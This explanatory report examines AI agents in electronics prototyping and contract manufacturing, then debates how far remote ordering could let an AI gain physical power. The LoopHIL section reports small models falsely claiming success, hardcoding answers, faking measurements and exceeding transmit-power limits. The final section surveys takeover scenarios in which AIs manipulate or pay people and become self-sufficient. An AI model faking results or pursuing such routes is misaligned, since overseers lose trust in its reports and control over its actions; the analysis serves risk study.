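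In 2025, Hu and Ash tested more students under time pressure, in a 30-minute laboratory exam on circuits with deliberate faults. Students could choose to consult a chatbot. The chatbots had a good deal of knowledge about electronics and made sensible suggestions, but they were weak at reasoning about images of circuits and were overconfident. Some students also lacked the basic knowledge to judge the advice. The study is mainly qualitative, so it gives little evidence of how many more faults the chatbots helped students find. Newer models may also be better at reading photographs.

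For the sensor, numerical readings would probably be more useful to an agent than photographs alone. Readings of 3.3 volts at the regulator and 0 volts at the processor, for example, narrow the search to a short stretch of copper and a few joints, which the person can then photograph close up.

### Agents that control the instruments

Agents do much better when they can take measurements themselves. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gave six models four radio tasks on a real bench. The hardest was to program a small tag that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal, so that a commercial receiver would accept its packets. This requires precise timing. If a timer is off by half a per cent, the code still compiles and runs normally, but the receiver rejects the packets.

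Each model tried each task twice, once using an ordinary coding agent with the hardware attached and once using LoopHIL, a set of tools that operates the instruments, summarises their measurements and identifies which device is probably at fault. The models completed 13 of 24 runs with the ordinary agents and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, the number of successful models rose from one to five. Both setups had the hardware, so the improvement came from the tools and expert notes that LoopHIL added.

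Summarising the measurements seems to help. LoopHIL reports features such as a signal's frequency because models have trouble with long lists of raw samples. *ChipBench* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated chip debugging, where adding a file of recorded signals improved results for 8 models and worsened them for 13. Those models were older, but an agent may still do better with a few well-chosen readings than with a complete recording.

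The median run with an ordinary agent took 286 seconds and cost 39 cents, and LoopHIL roughly halved the time on tasks that a model completed both with and without it. However, people had already built the bench and connected the instruments, and the agents changed only firmware and settings. The results are good evidence that agents can debug firmware on working hardware, but they don't show that an agent can find a cracked joint or repair a badly designed board.

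Somebody other than the agent should check the results, because the two smallest models made 11 false claims of success. In some cases, they wrote the expected answer into their program or generated the "measurement" in software. A remote bench also needs limits that the agent can't change. Without LoopHIL's limits, agents on the simplest task transmitted at up to 19 decibels above the requested level, or about 80 times the power.

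### A board that an agent built and tested

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, let an agent design, build and test a circuit board. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a robot arm, a desktop printer that draws tracks in silver ink, a placement machine and test instruments. A person asked for a notch filter, which removes one frequency from a signal. The agent chose to remove 60 Hz mains hum, and the person approved its plan. The agent finished the job in 2 hours 39 minutes, while a person stood by the emergency stop without touching the bench. It also recovered from faults, for example by reseating a tool that the printer hadn't recognised.

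The board had 14 parts, six of which were contact discs for testing. It removed the hum but failed one of the four checks because it weakened very slow signals too much, with a loss of 1.29 decibels at 1 Hz against a limit of 0.6. The agent concluded that the filter's resistance was too high for the load on its output.

A simple calculation supports this. A very slow signal passes through two resistors in series, with a total of 52.8 kilohms, before it reaches the load:

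fraction of the signal that remains = load ÷ (load + 52.8 kilohms)

The agent had assumed a load of 909 kilohms, which gives a voltage gain of 0.945, a loss of 0.49 decibels. From the measurements it estimated a load of about 340 kilohms, which gives a gain of 0.866. That is a loss of 1.25 decibels, close to the measured value. It then designed a new board with every resistance divided by ten and every capacitance multiplied by ten. This leaves the filter's frequency unchanged but cuts the calculated loss to 0.13 decibels.

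The agent drew the new board but didn't build it, so the repair is untested. The extra load may have come from leakage across the board or from the test equipment, whose documentation lists a 500-kilohm path to ground that could explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues consider the agent's analysis and new design imperfect. Still, the agent made a real measurement, found a plausible cause and turned it into a specific change. Those steps are most of what an engineer does between two versions of a board.

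### Ways to shorten the wait

Better simulation can catch some faults before anyone orders a part. JARVIS's agent rehearsed the whole job in a simulated copy of the bench and found five defects. One was in the test, which skipped the frequencies around 60 Hz and would have failed a correct board. For firmware, *EmbedGym* (2026) offers simulated boards on which an agent can change sensor readings and press buttons. A real board on a quiet bench may keep reporting the same temperature and never trigger a fault that occurs only at other readings.

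Siemens claims in a product fact sheet that its manufacturability checks reduce respins by 57 per cent on average, but that is a vendor's figure for its own software. Chip projects spend about half their time on verification and nearly all still need another version, so it would be unwise to expect too much from such checks. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that parts which pass their own checks can still fail together, sometimes in ways that engineers discover only at bring-up. JARVIS had a simpler version of this problem, because its simulation used the wrong load and so predicted that the board would pass.

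Reusing proven modules reduces the number of things that can go wrong. If the sensor's owner reused a case base and lid that already fit, the chance of success in the example would rise from 0.59 to 0.73. Survey evidence shows a smaller benefit. Lifecycle Insights found that companies that made the most use of simulation, design reuse and similar practices needed 5.5 respins or prototypes per project, 11 per cent fewer than the 6.2 needed by companies that made the least. The survey doesn't separate the effect of reuse from that of simulation, and it left out the simplest boards, where the firm expects advanced methods to help less.

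Some delays are much easier to prevent. Cadence's *Why PCB Data Management Is an Engineering Problem* describes a typical case in which a factory receives files based on an outdated schematic, and an engineer then spends three days looking for a layout fault. An agent could prevent this by recording which schematic produced each set of files and checking the record before every order.

Remote test rigs shorten diagnosis, and LoopHIL is good evidence that they work for firmware. Someone could plug each new board into a rig and leave the agent to run the tests, but the owner would still have to wait for the factory and the courier. If testing took three days of the 14-day cycle and a rig cut that to a few hours, the cycle would still last about 11 days.

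A bench like JARVIS's also removes the need for a courier, and could in principle build more than 100 simple boards in two weeks. Its boards have no drilled holes, so it couldn't make the sensor's four-layer board. But an agent could use it to test one doubtful part of the circuit in an afternoon, then order the full board from a factory.

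## Moving to volume production with a contract manufacturer

Someone who builds five sensors by hand can file a tight opening wider or resolder a bad joint. But if the owner wants 5,000, workers who have never met the designer must get the same result every time. O'Reilly's *The hardware startup* distinguishes manufacturing from prototyping in much the same way. The owner would normally hire a contract manufacturer to buy the components and assemble, test and pack the sensors.

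An agent can handle most of the correspondence, but the manufacturer usually wants a customer whose finances it can check and whose representatives can sign a contract. The customer also has to commit far more money before receiving any sensors.

### Finding a factory that wants the order

LANPDT's *How to Choose an Electronics Contract Manufacturer* recommends sending every shortlisted manufacturer the same package: Gerber files, assembly drawings, a bill of materials with approved substitutes, test requirements and the expected annual volume. An agent could prepare this package and compare the quotes.

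In July 2026 Alibaba introduced an agent on its wholesale marketplace that negotiates with suppliers. It contacts several at once, follows up day and night, and bargains within the buyer's limits. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), it can negotiate sample costs, minimum quantities and shipping terms as well as prices, and can use one supplier's best offer in talks with another. The buyer still has to approve the price, terms and purchase order, and confirm every payment. Alibaba says the wider platform has more than 10 million monthly users, but that isn't evidence that the agent finds good factories.

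Buyers' guides recommend visiting the factory. The Department of Energy's *Best Practices for Training Startups to work with Manufacturers* (2021) advises start-ups to meet manufacturers in person and to check a plant's cleanliness, space and system for tracking orders. LANPDT's *Electronics Contract Manufacturing* adds that the buyer should audit the line that will build the product, since a showroom may look much better than that line. The visit needs a person, but the buyer can send someone else.

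Manufacturers also choose their customers. On the blog Bunnie Studios, the hardware engineer Bunnie Huang recommends the largest factory whose boss the customer can still talk to regularly, because a bigger one may push a small customer's job aside. Altium's *5 Golden Rules for Finding Your Perfect Contract Manufacturer* suggests providing about 10 per cent of the plant's revenue, and warns that a customer below 5 per cent is unlikely to get priority. If the finished sensors cost $20 each, an order of 5,000 a year would be worth $100,000, which is 10 per cent of revenue for a plant with sales of only $1 million. JLC, by contrast, depends little on its largest customers, so even a small buyer can get a board made.

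### Signatures, credit and deposits

Many foreign companies ask Chinese factories to sign an NNN agreement before showing them a valuable design. The factory promises not to disclose the design, use it for its own products or sell directly to the customer's buyers. The law firm Harris Sliwoski's guide *Do I Need a China NNN Agreement or a China Manufacturing Agreement?* recommends that the customer sign a full manufacturing agreement after choosing a factory and before paying for tooling or sending a deposit.

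The customer first has to find out which company it is dealing with. A salesperson may represent a Hong Kong trading company while a separate mainland company, which has signed nothing, runs the factory. Harris Sliwoski's *China NNN Agreements* says that in about 10 to 15 per cent of cases, the firm's basic checks reveal a Chinese company that its client shouldn't do business with. The firm sells these checks and contracts, but *Negotiating a commercial agreement in China*, from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, similarly recommends verifying the company's registration and the signer's authority, and getting the company's official stamp, or chop, on the agreement.

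An agent could look up the manufacturer's registration and draft the contract. The law firm Harris Sliwoski has seen AI-drafted contracts that left the governing law and the court blank for a lawyer to fill in. Newer models may do this less often. The parties can sign remotely, but the contract has to bind a person or company, not the agent.

The manufacturer then decides how much credit to give. Flex's *Manufacturing Services Agreement* (2022), the standard contract of a large contract manufacturer, requires financial information from the customer and sets a credit limit. Flex may also ask for a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) covering everything Flex could lose. Flex doesn't start preparing for production until the customer has paid for any special equipment. For exports, the customer must name the end users, end uses and destination countries.

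A new company with no financial history would find this much harder than paying by card on a website. It could offer to pay in advance, so that the manufacturer would worry less about its credit, but it would then have little leverage if the goods were late or faulty.

### Moulding or printing the case

At 5,000 units the owner might replace the aluminium case with a moulded plastic one. In a price table from Fictiv, five moulded parts cost $1,890.11 each, or $9,451 in total, nearly all of which pays for the mould. A thousand cost $10.92 each, of which about $1.47 pays for plastic and machine time if the mould costs $9,450. Printing the same part by MJF, the powder process described earlier, costs $15.19 each in a batch of 500.

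break-even quantity = mould cost ÷ (printed price − moulded price)

= $9,450 ÷ ($15.19 − $1.47) = 689

The break-even quantity of 689 assumes that the printed price stays at $15.19 per part above 500 pieces. If the sensor's base and lid each cost the same as Fictiv's part, the owner needs two moulds, but the printing cost doubles too, so the break-even quantity is still 689 sensors. For 5,000 sensors, printing both halves would cost about $152,000 and moulding them about $32,000.

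The result depends heavily on the price of the mould and on who does the printing, as figures from EnhancePD and Prusa's *Injection Molding vs. 3D Printing* show.

| Part | Mould | Printed, each | Moulded, each | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictiv's example part | $9,450 | $15.19 | $1.47 | 689 |
| EnhancePD's 42 g housing | $26,000 | $22.00 | $0.62 | 1,216 |
| The same housing with a cheaper aluminium mould | $8,000 | $22.00 | $0.85 | 378 |
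| EnhancePD's 180 g enclosure | $38,000 | $68.00 | $1.15 | 568 |
| Prusa's display case | €6,000 | €0.25 to €0.32 | €0.18 | About 80,000 |

Prusa makes 3D printers and runs its own print farm, so its price for printed parts doesn't include a bureau's profit. For a customer who pays a bureau, the break-even point is far below Vernon's estimate of hundreds of thousands of units for products made with moulds and dies. It is also below the 10,000 units at which moulding becomes cheaper in the Department of Energy guide.

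Design mistakes are more expensive and slower to fix with moulding than with printing. If the first pair of moulds were unusable and the owner had to buy another, the break-even quantity would double to 1,378. Fictiv quotes 30 business days for moulded parts, including making the mould, and three for printed ones. It therefore makes sense to print the case until the design stops changing.

Paying for a mould doesn't settle who owns it or whether the factory must release it. Harris Sliwoski advises agreeing on both before production, because a factory that holds the moulds can make it very hard for the customer to switch manufacturers.

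### Buying components before the orders are certain

Components can take months to arrive, so the manufacturer has to buy them before it knows exactly how many sensors the customer will need. Under Flex's contract, the customer sends a 12-month forecast every month and places firm orders for the first three months. An owner who forecasts 1,000 sensors a month at $20 each is committed to $60,000 of orders at any time. Sanmina (2016), another contract manufacturer, allowed no rescheduling of orders due within 30 days, but let customers reschedule 15 per cent of an order due in 31 to 60 days and 30 per cent of one due in 61 to 90.

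There will also be leftover parts because, as Huang explains, many components come only on reels of 3,000. Building 5,000 sensors that each use one such chip requires two reels and leaves 1,000 chips unused. A later batch can use them unless a revised design removes that chip. Flex requires its customers to buy obsolete stock and any stock that has been in excess for three months.

Forecasts, purchase orders and stock reports are all messages, so this work suits an agent. The agent would also have to track deadlines. For example, if a customer doesn't object in writing within 14 days to Flex's monthly report of excess stock, the report counts as agreed under the contract.

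### Trial builds, certification and acceptance

Manufacturers usually increase production through three trial builds, although companies define the first two differently, according to Instrumental's *Hardware engineers speak in code*. The engineering validation build tests whether the product works with its intended components and shape. Embedded Artistry's *Engineering Validation and Test* puts its typical size at 3 to 50 units, so the owner's first five sensors would roughly correspond to it. The team repeats this build if it reveals a major design flaw, according to Bolt's *The Illustrated Guide to Product Development*.

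The design validation build, usually 20 to 200 units, fixes the dimensions, materials and finish. The production validation build then tests the actual production line, including its workers, moulds and test equipment. An agent can compare the test results from each build with the specification, but someone has to be on site to notice that a worker is struggling with the seal or that the lids scratch each other in their tray.

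Embedded Artistry's *Design Validation and Test* places product certification in the design validation stage. For example, a laboratory may test whether the sensor causes radio interference. The owner can book the test by email and send samples by courier, but Vernon complains that customers of American laboratories can wait months for a few hours of testing. For many electronic products sold in the European Union, a named person must also sign a declaration that the product meets the rules.

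When the finished sensors arrive, Flex's customers have ten business days to inspect and reject them. After that, the contract treats them as accepted. Flex guarantees its workmanship for a year but not the customer's design, and the guarantee excludes prototypes and trial units. If every sensor reads two degrees too high because of a mistake in the circuit design, the owner has to pay.

The owner can also hire an inspection company to test a sample at the factory before the goods leave. If 4 per cent of the sensors are faulty, an inspector who tests 20 randomly chosen units has a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) of finding no fault. With 80 units, the chance falls to 4 per cent. An agent can choose the sample size and read the report, but the manufacturing agreement has to give the inspector access and specify what happens if the batch fails.

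### Why so many products arrive late

Crowdfunding campaigns provide some of the best records of small teams attempting volume production, because the teams publicly promise a delivery date. *Identifying challenges in crowdfunded product development* (Jensen and Özkil, 2018) studied 114 hardware campaigns on Kickstarter. Only 36 delivered on time. Another 50 were more than a year late, and only five of those had delivered anything by the time of the study.

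Poor manufacturing quality was the most common problem in product development, affecting 32 campaigns. Sixteen had trouble getting components, and 12 struggled to turn a proof of concept into something a factory could make. The team behind Miito, an alternative to the electric kettle, had working prototypes and €818,098 from 6,052 backers, but halted the project after losing its manufacturer and running into certification problems and rising costs.

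*Entrepreneurial Learning and Strategic Foresight* (Peterson and Wu, 2021) examined 722 hardware projects by 314 entrepreneurs and found that they missed their predicted delivery dates by nearly six weeks more with each successive project. They kept adding features, which affected more of the production process than they expected. One founder added sensor compatibility to a Bluetooth toy brick and went through seven manufacturers before finding one that could make it. Another company added packaging to its light-up masks, which required a second plant, a contractor to translate between the two plants, and a different warehouse. The first batch was poor, and unpacking, correcting and repacking it took another month.

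These studies are good evidence that volume production is hard for small teams, but they don't isolate the effect of distance. Many of the founders were inexperienced, and some didn't approach a manufacturer until they had raised the money. Products other than hardware may fare better. Motherboard reported a much larger survey of Kickstarter backers across all categories, in which about 65 per cent agreed that their reward had arrived on time. An AI agent might foresee more of the consequences of a new feature than a busy founder would, but nobody in these studies used one.

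### Directing a factory from another country

When the pandemic stopped Apple's engineers from traveling to factories in China, they used live video and iPads to guide local contractors through tasks such as assembling prototype iPhones. Apple had previously booked 50 business-class seats a day between San Francisco and Shanghai, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple remote working proving vital in China despite US return to office*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The 2020 iPhones came out one to two months late, though the pandemic disrupted much more than travel.

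Apple still had engineers in China. AppleInsider reported that they began as "eyes and ears" for their American colleagues and gradually gained more authority to solve problems themselves. An agent would need similar help. An inspector can check 80 sensors against a list, but a local engineer can also work out why the lids don't close and persuade the factory to change how it makes them. The sensor's owner could hire such an engineer for a few days, though the cost is easier to justify for 5,000 units than for five.

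Many more people therefore learn about a product in volume production than in a small box build. The manufacturer's engineers study the design to quote for it, and its buyers order every component. A certification laboratory and an inspector may also see the finished device. The Department of Energy guide encourages start-ups to explain the whole product to the manufacturer, because an engineer who understands it can spot problems early. That engineer might also notice that a product doesn't match its description, but he or she has a commercial reason to keep the customer happy and may have a duty of confidentiality.

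## How much physical power remote ordering gives an AI system

A contract manufacturer can give a customer on another continent the use of an entire factory. Writers on AI risk disagree about what a capable AI system could do with that access. Some expect it to gain control over the physical world through an internet connection, while others expect suppliers, laws and slow physical work to hold it back for decades.

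People judging how much physical power remote ordering gives an AI system often have different achievements in mind. Getting a bracket made is much easier than getting a device to work, and both are far easier than running an economy without people.

| Threshold | Whose cooperation the system needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a part | An account holder, someone's money and one supplier | Good: Adom's agent reached a final quote, and other tools can place paid orders |
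| Obtaining a working device | Several suppliers, and somebody to assemble and test it | Partial: JARVIS's agent built a simple board on a prepared bench, and the board failed one of four checks |
| Sustaining production without human cooperation | Nobody's | Almost none: people still load, repair and supply the machines |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has written most about the last threshold. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. The population would need its own chips, power plants and robots, and the means to replace them. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds that AI systems might take over the world and stay in control while they still depended on people for important physical work.

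### Mail order and hired hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim about remote access in his essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes in a revised version. He argues that a sufficiently capable system with "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the system orders biological materials online and gets an unsuspecting person to combine them. He presents this as a lower bound on what such a system could do.

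*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tells a story along these lines. Its AI, Sable, eventually becomes independent, but at first it relies on people. According to The Spectator, it attracts devoted followers, pays organised criminals and sets up a robotics laboratory in a remote barn, with money from a person it manipulates through gambling wins.

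Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people would be dangerous if there were enough of them. The example supposes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run copies for a total of:

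10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

In Karnofsky's scenario, 300 million copies of an AI system could work for a year each, doing whatever a person can do from a remote computer. They could earn money, recruit people to rent property, or sign contracts electronically and wire the payments themselves. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are working together against humanity and asks only whether they could win.

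On-demand suppliers sell to strangers, and machinists often don't know whom they are working for or why, so an AI wouldn't have to deceive a machinist to get an ordinary part made.

Volume production is harder to arrange. An AI can produce an electronic signature, as Karnofsky suggests, but the signature is of little use to a contract manufacturer that can't hold a person or company to the agreement. Even to make a single device, the AI needs someone to assemble it.

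A person willing to lend their name, bank account and workbench could fill most of these gaps. But that person could have ordered parts without an AI, so the AI mainly contributes design skill and hours of work. Agents are still much better at routing small circuit boards than at designing mechanical parts from a written description.

The hours matter less than one would expect from Karnofsky's numbers, because factories have limited capacity. If one in ten of the 300 million copies ordered a single part in a year, they would place 30 million orders, more than JLC handled in 2025. Extra copies could improve the designs and look for other suppliers, but they couldn't add a drilling machine unless somebody built and installed it. Such a sudden rise in orders would also be hard to hide.

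Lawfare's review of the 2025 book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The evidence from on-demand manufacturing can't settle that question either. It shows that strangers can buy ordinary parts, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on using purchases to create technology that nobody has built yet.

### How far thinking can replace testing

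Whether an AI could build such technology depends partly on how many physical experiments it would need. The book's online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that waiting for results would slow down even a very fast thinker. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip would be only 2.5 times as fast, and no car could shorten the hour in the shop.

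Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better thinker would also find ways to shorten that last hour. It might realise that existing data contain the answer, choose a quicker test or run many rough tests in parallel. It could also design something that works whichever of its guesses is right. Circuit designers do this on a small scale when they leave room on a board for either of two components.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* replies that a system can learn from much less data than people need, but still needs some. Nobody has measured how a completely new kind of tiny machine would interact with itself and its surroundings, so some experiments would have to be physical. "AGI Ruin" itself says that a million failed attempts at such a machine would be too expensive, so it expects a capable system to apply what it has learned elsewhere.

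Both sides can point to evidence from electronics. JARVIS's agent might have avoided its wrong assumption about the filter's load by reading the test equipment's documentation more carefully, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But if a supplier hasn't published its bending data, reasoning alone can't determine the right dimensions for the sensor's case, and somebody has to ask the supplier or bend a piece of metal to find out.

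The Human Genome Project, one of the supplement's examples, also supports both views. Better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years, but the whole project still took 13 years, two fewer than expected.

This factual disagreement matters most for technology that doesn't exist yet. A better designer might need two or three fewer revised versions of a temperature sensor, whose components have datasheets and reference designs. Each remaining version would still take days or weeks to arrive.

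For more ambitious technologies, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes choosing one and estimating how long AIs would take to develop it, given what they can do and which machines they control. It argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but rarely about how difficult particular inventions are. Such estimates can be useful long before the technology exists. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked successful examples. It knows of only one public analysis of the kind it proposes, a study of energy production after human-level AI.

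### Slow adoption and the single buyer

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that better AI leads quickly to more power over the world. They describe AI as a technology that people can understand the way they understand electricity or the internet. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They don't deny that the effects could be large, since electricity transformed the world too.

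Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the making of useful products from it, and the spread of those products. Narayanan notes in slides on the essay that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful. The two expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. They developed the point in a May 2025 newsletter post, "AGI is not a milestone", where they argue that no level of capability will lead to sudden effects.

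Industrial robots have existed for decades, but most ordinary machine shops still don't use them to load or unload parts. In circuit design, there is an equally clear gap between test scores and useful products. The best model in HWE-Bench got most connections right but got few complete designs right.

But an agent can order a part through a web form built for human customers, without waiting for machine shops to adopt AI. Online ordering has already spread, and SendCutSend also publishes instructions for agents. Slow adoption across an industry does little to restrain a single buyer, who needs only one supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies more to how soon AI will transform factories than to whether an agent can get something made in them.

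Their critics mostly dispute the conclusion they draw from slow adoption. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A version posted on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not a normal technology. The two sides could agree about the next ten years of manufacturing and still disagree about what follows.

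### People as the hands of an automated economy

Forethought, a research organisation, expects the physical economy to change much faster. Its researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make this case in *The industrial explosion* (2025). In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week, and the natural resources that might limit it. One reader of the 2025 article objected that a solar-powered factory might take much longer to double than the article estimated, because of the energy involved.

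Rodriguez reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of advanced AI, suggested in an interview that superintelligent systems might coach unskilled people through construction work over their phones before robots took over the work.

Remote ordering already resembles in one respect the phase of Forethought's forecast in which AI directs human workers, because workers follow instructions from a customer they never meet. Apple's engineers gave more detailed instructions when they guided contractors in China by live video. But a supplier's staff know their own machines and need little teaching from the customer, while Forethought's forecast depends on AI making workers far more productive at unfamiliar jobs. The student who debugged circuits with GPT-4o had to keep reminding it how the wires ran, which is discouraging, though the evidence is old.

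The most detailed calculation of what might follow is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder uses US government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He calculates that if robots and computer chips replaced the workers, the economy could double its physical output roughly every year without any new technology. Such growth is impossible today because a new factory needs new workers. An economy that could manufacture its workers would have a reason to put far more of its output into expansion.

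The calculation assumes an AI that can do the work people do, at a competitive cost. Even then, Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because few robots exist at the start.

Binder also gives a simple example of why companies would buy robots. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour saves:

$30 × 24 × 7 = $5,040 a week

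The robot would pay for itself in six weeks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more doubtful about how long robots will last. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. By then it would have saved only about $5,000, so whether it was worth buying would depend on the cost of the repair.

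Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 5* breaks down the work that a self-reproducing economy would need. More than half of the tasks either need no body or aren't needed once people have gone. About 6 per cent involve operating vehicles and similar machines, 8 per cent involve reading instruments or inspecting things, and 33 per cent require movement and skilled hands. Of this manual work, half is in factories, where machines encounter the fewest surprises, 32 per cent is outdoors, and 18 per cent is maintenance and repair.

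Binder guesses that a few per cent of all tasks would defeat an attempt to automate everything today, above all routing floppy things and working by feel where nobody can see. The wire-harness evidence points the same way. But Binder argues that a few stubborn tasks needn't hold growth back for long, because people whose other work has disappeared can do them:

possible expansion with the same workforce = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

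The last steps of automation allow much more growth than the early ones. If people still did one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Audi puts automation in much of harness making at about 10 per cent at most. If that is a share of working hours, the same workers could expand production there by only a ninth. At the 90 per cent that the Next2OEM demonstration line reached, they could expand it tenfold.

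The formula also assumes that workers can be wherever the remaining tasks are. Lee points out that a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile for the 1 per cent of its work that a robot can't do, and that the same is true of many other mines, forests and telephone poles. Lee therefore thinks an economy run by AI would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands, and that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then keep the machines running.

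Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, has a median estimate of 50 years and thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about facts. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, while Lee has doubts about their hands, durability and repair costs. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories using textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of the industry's unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that later systems will learn unfamiliar jobs faster.

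We can learn a good deal from on-demand manufacturing about how much production depends on people now, but very little about how fast that will change. In a later article in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes testing autonomy by asking how much output would fall if people stopped working. In every major sector, it would still fall by 100 per cent. The best machine shops run unattended for part of the day, but they too would stop when they ran out of loaded material or a tool broke. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson think robots could remove the limits that the cost and supply of human labour place on what people can build, and want safety research specifically on such robots.

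### Which limits could change quickly

How long today's limits last depends on their cause. Some come from the properties of materials and machines, and others from decisions by companies or governments.

| Limit | Source | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and delivery take days | Matter | Faster machines or a workshop near the user, though some delay remains |
| Robots struggle with wires, seals and repairs | Matter, given today's robots | Better robots, or products that suit them |
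| Some design faults appear only in a real object | Matter | Better simulation and more data from suppliers |
| JLCPCB approves companies before they can order by API | Business practice | A decision by JLCPCB |
| Engineers review orders after payment | Business practice | Software that suppliers trust to find the same faults |
| Contract manufacturers want a customer with good credit | Business practice | Payment in advance |
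| Some designs and goods need an export licence | Law | A new rule or a suspension |
| A contract must bind a person or company | Law | Legislation on AI agents |

Suppliers are unlikely to stop reviewing paid orders while mistakes still waste metal and machine time. JLCPCB could more easily change how it approves API customers. If it accepted new accounts tomorrow, an agent could do more without any advance in AI or robotics.

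The law can also change suddenly. The US government suspended its Affiliates Rule within two months of publishing it. Binder expects regulation to delay an automated economy but not stop it, because production would move to places that allowed it, and those places would grow rich. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough.

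Cotra's forecast need not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades, because the two concern different businesses. Cotra is writing about AI companies and their suppliers, which are lightly regulated and eager to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about work in which mistakes have serious consequences. On-demand manufacturers are like the AI companies in how they handle ordering software, and like the more cautious businesses in how they handle defence work, so their website may change in a month while their procedure for a controlled drawing stays the same for years.

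Companies and governments can also tighten these limits. A supplier worried about unsupervised agents could require a named person to confirm every order above a certain price, or any order for an unusual material. It could do this much sooner than anyone could build a robot to replace its staff.
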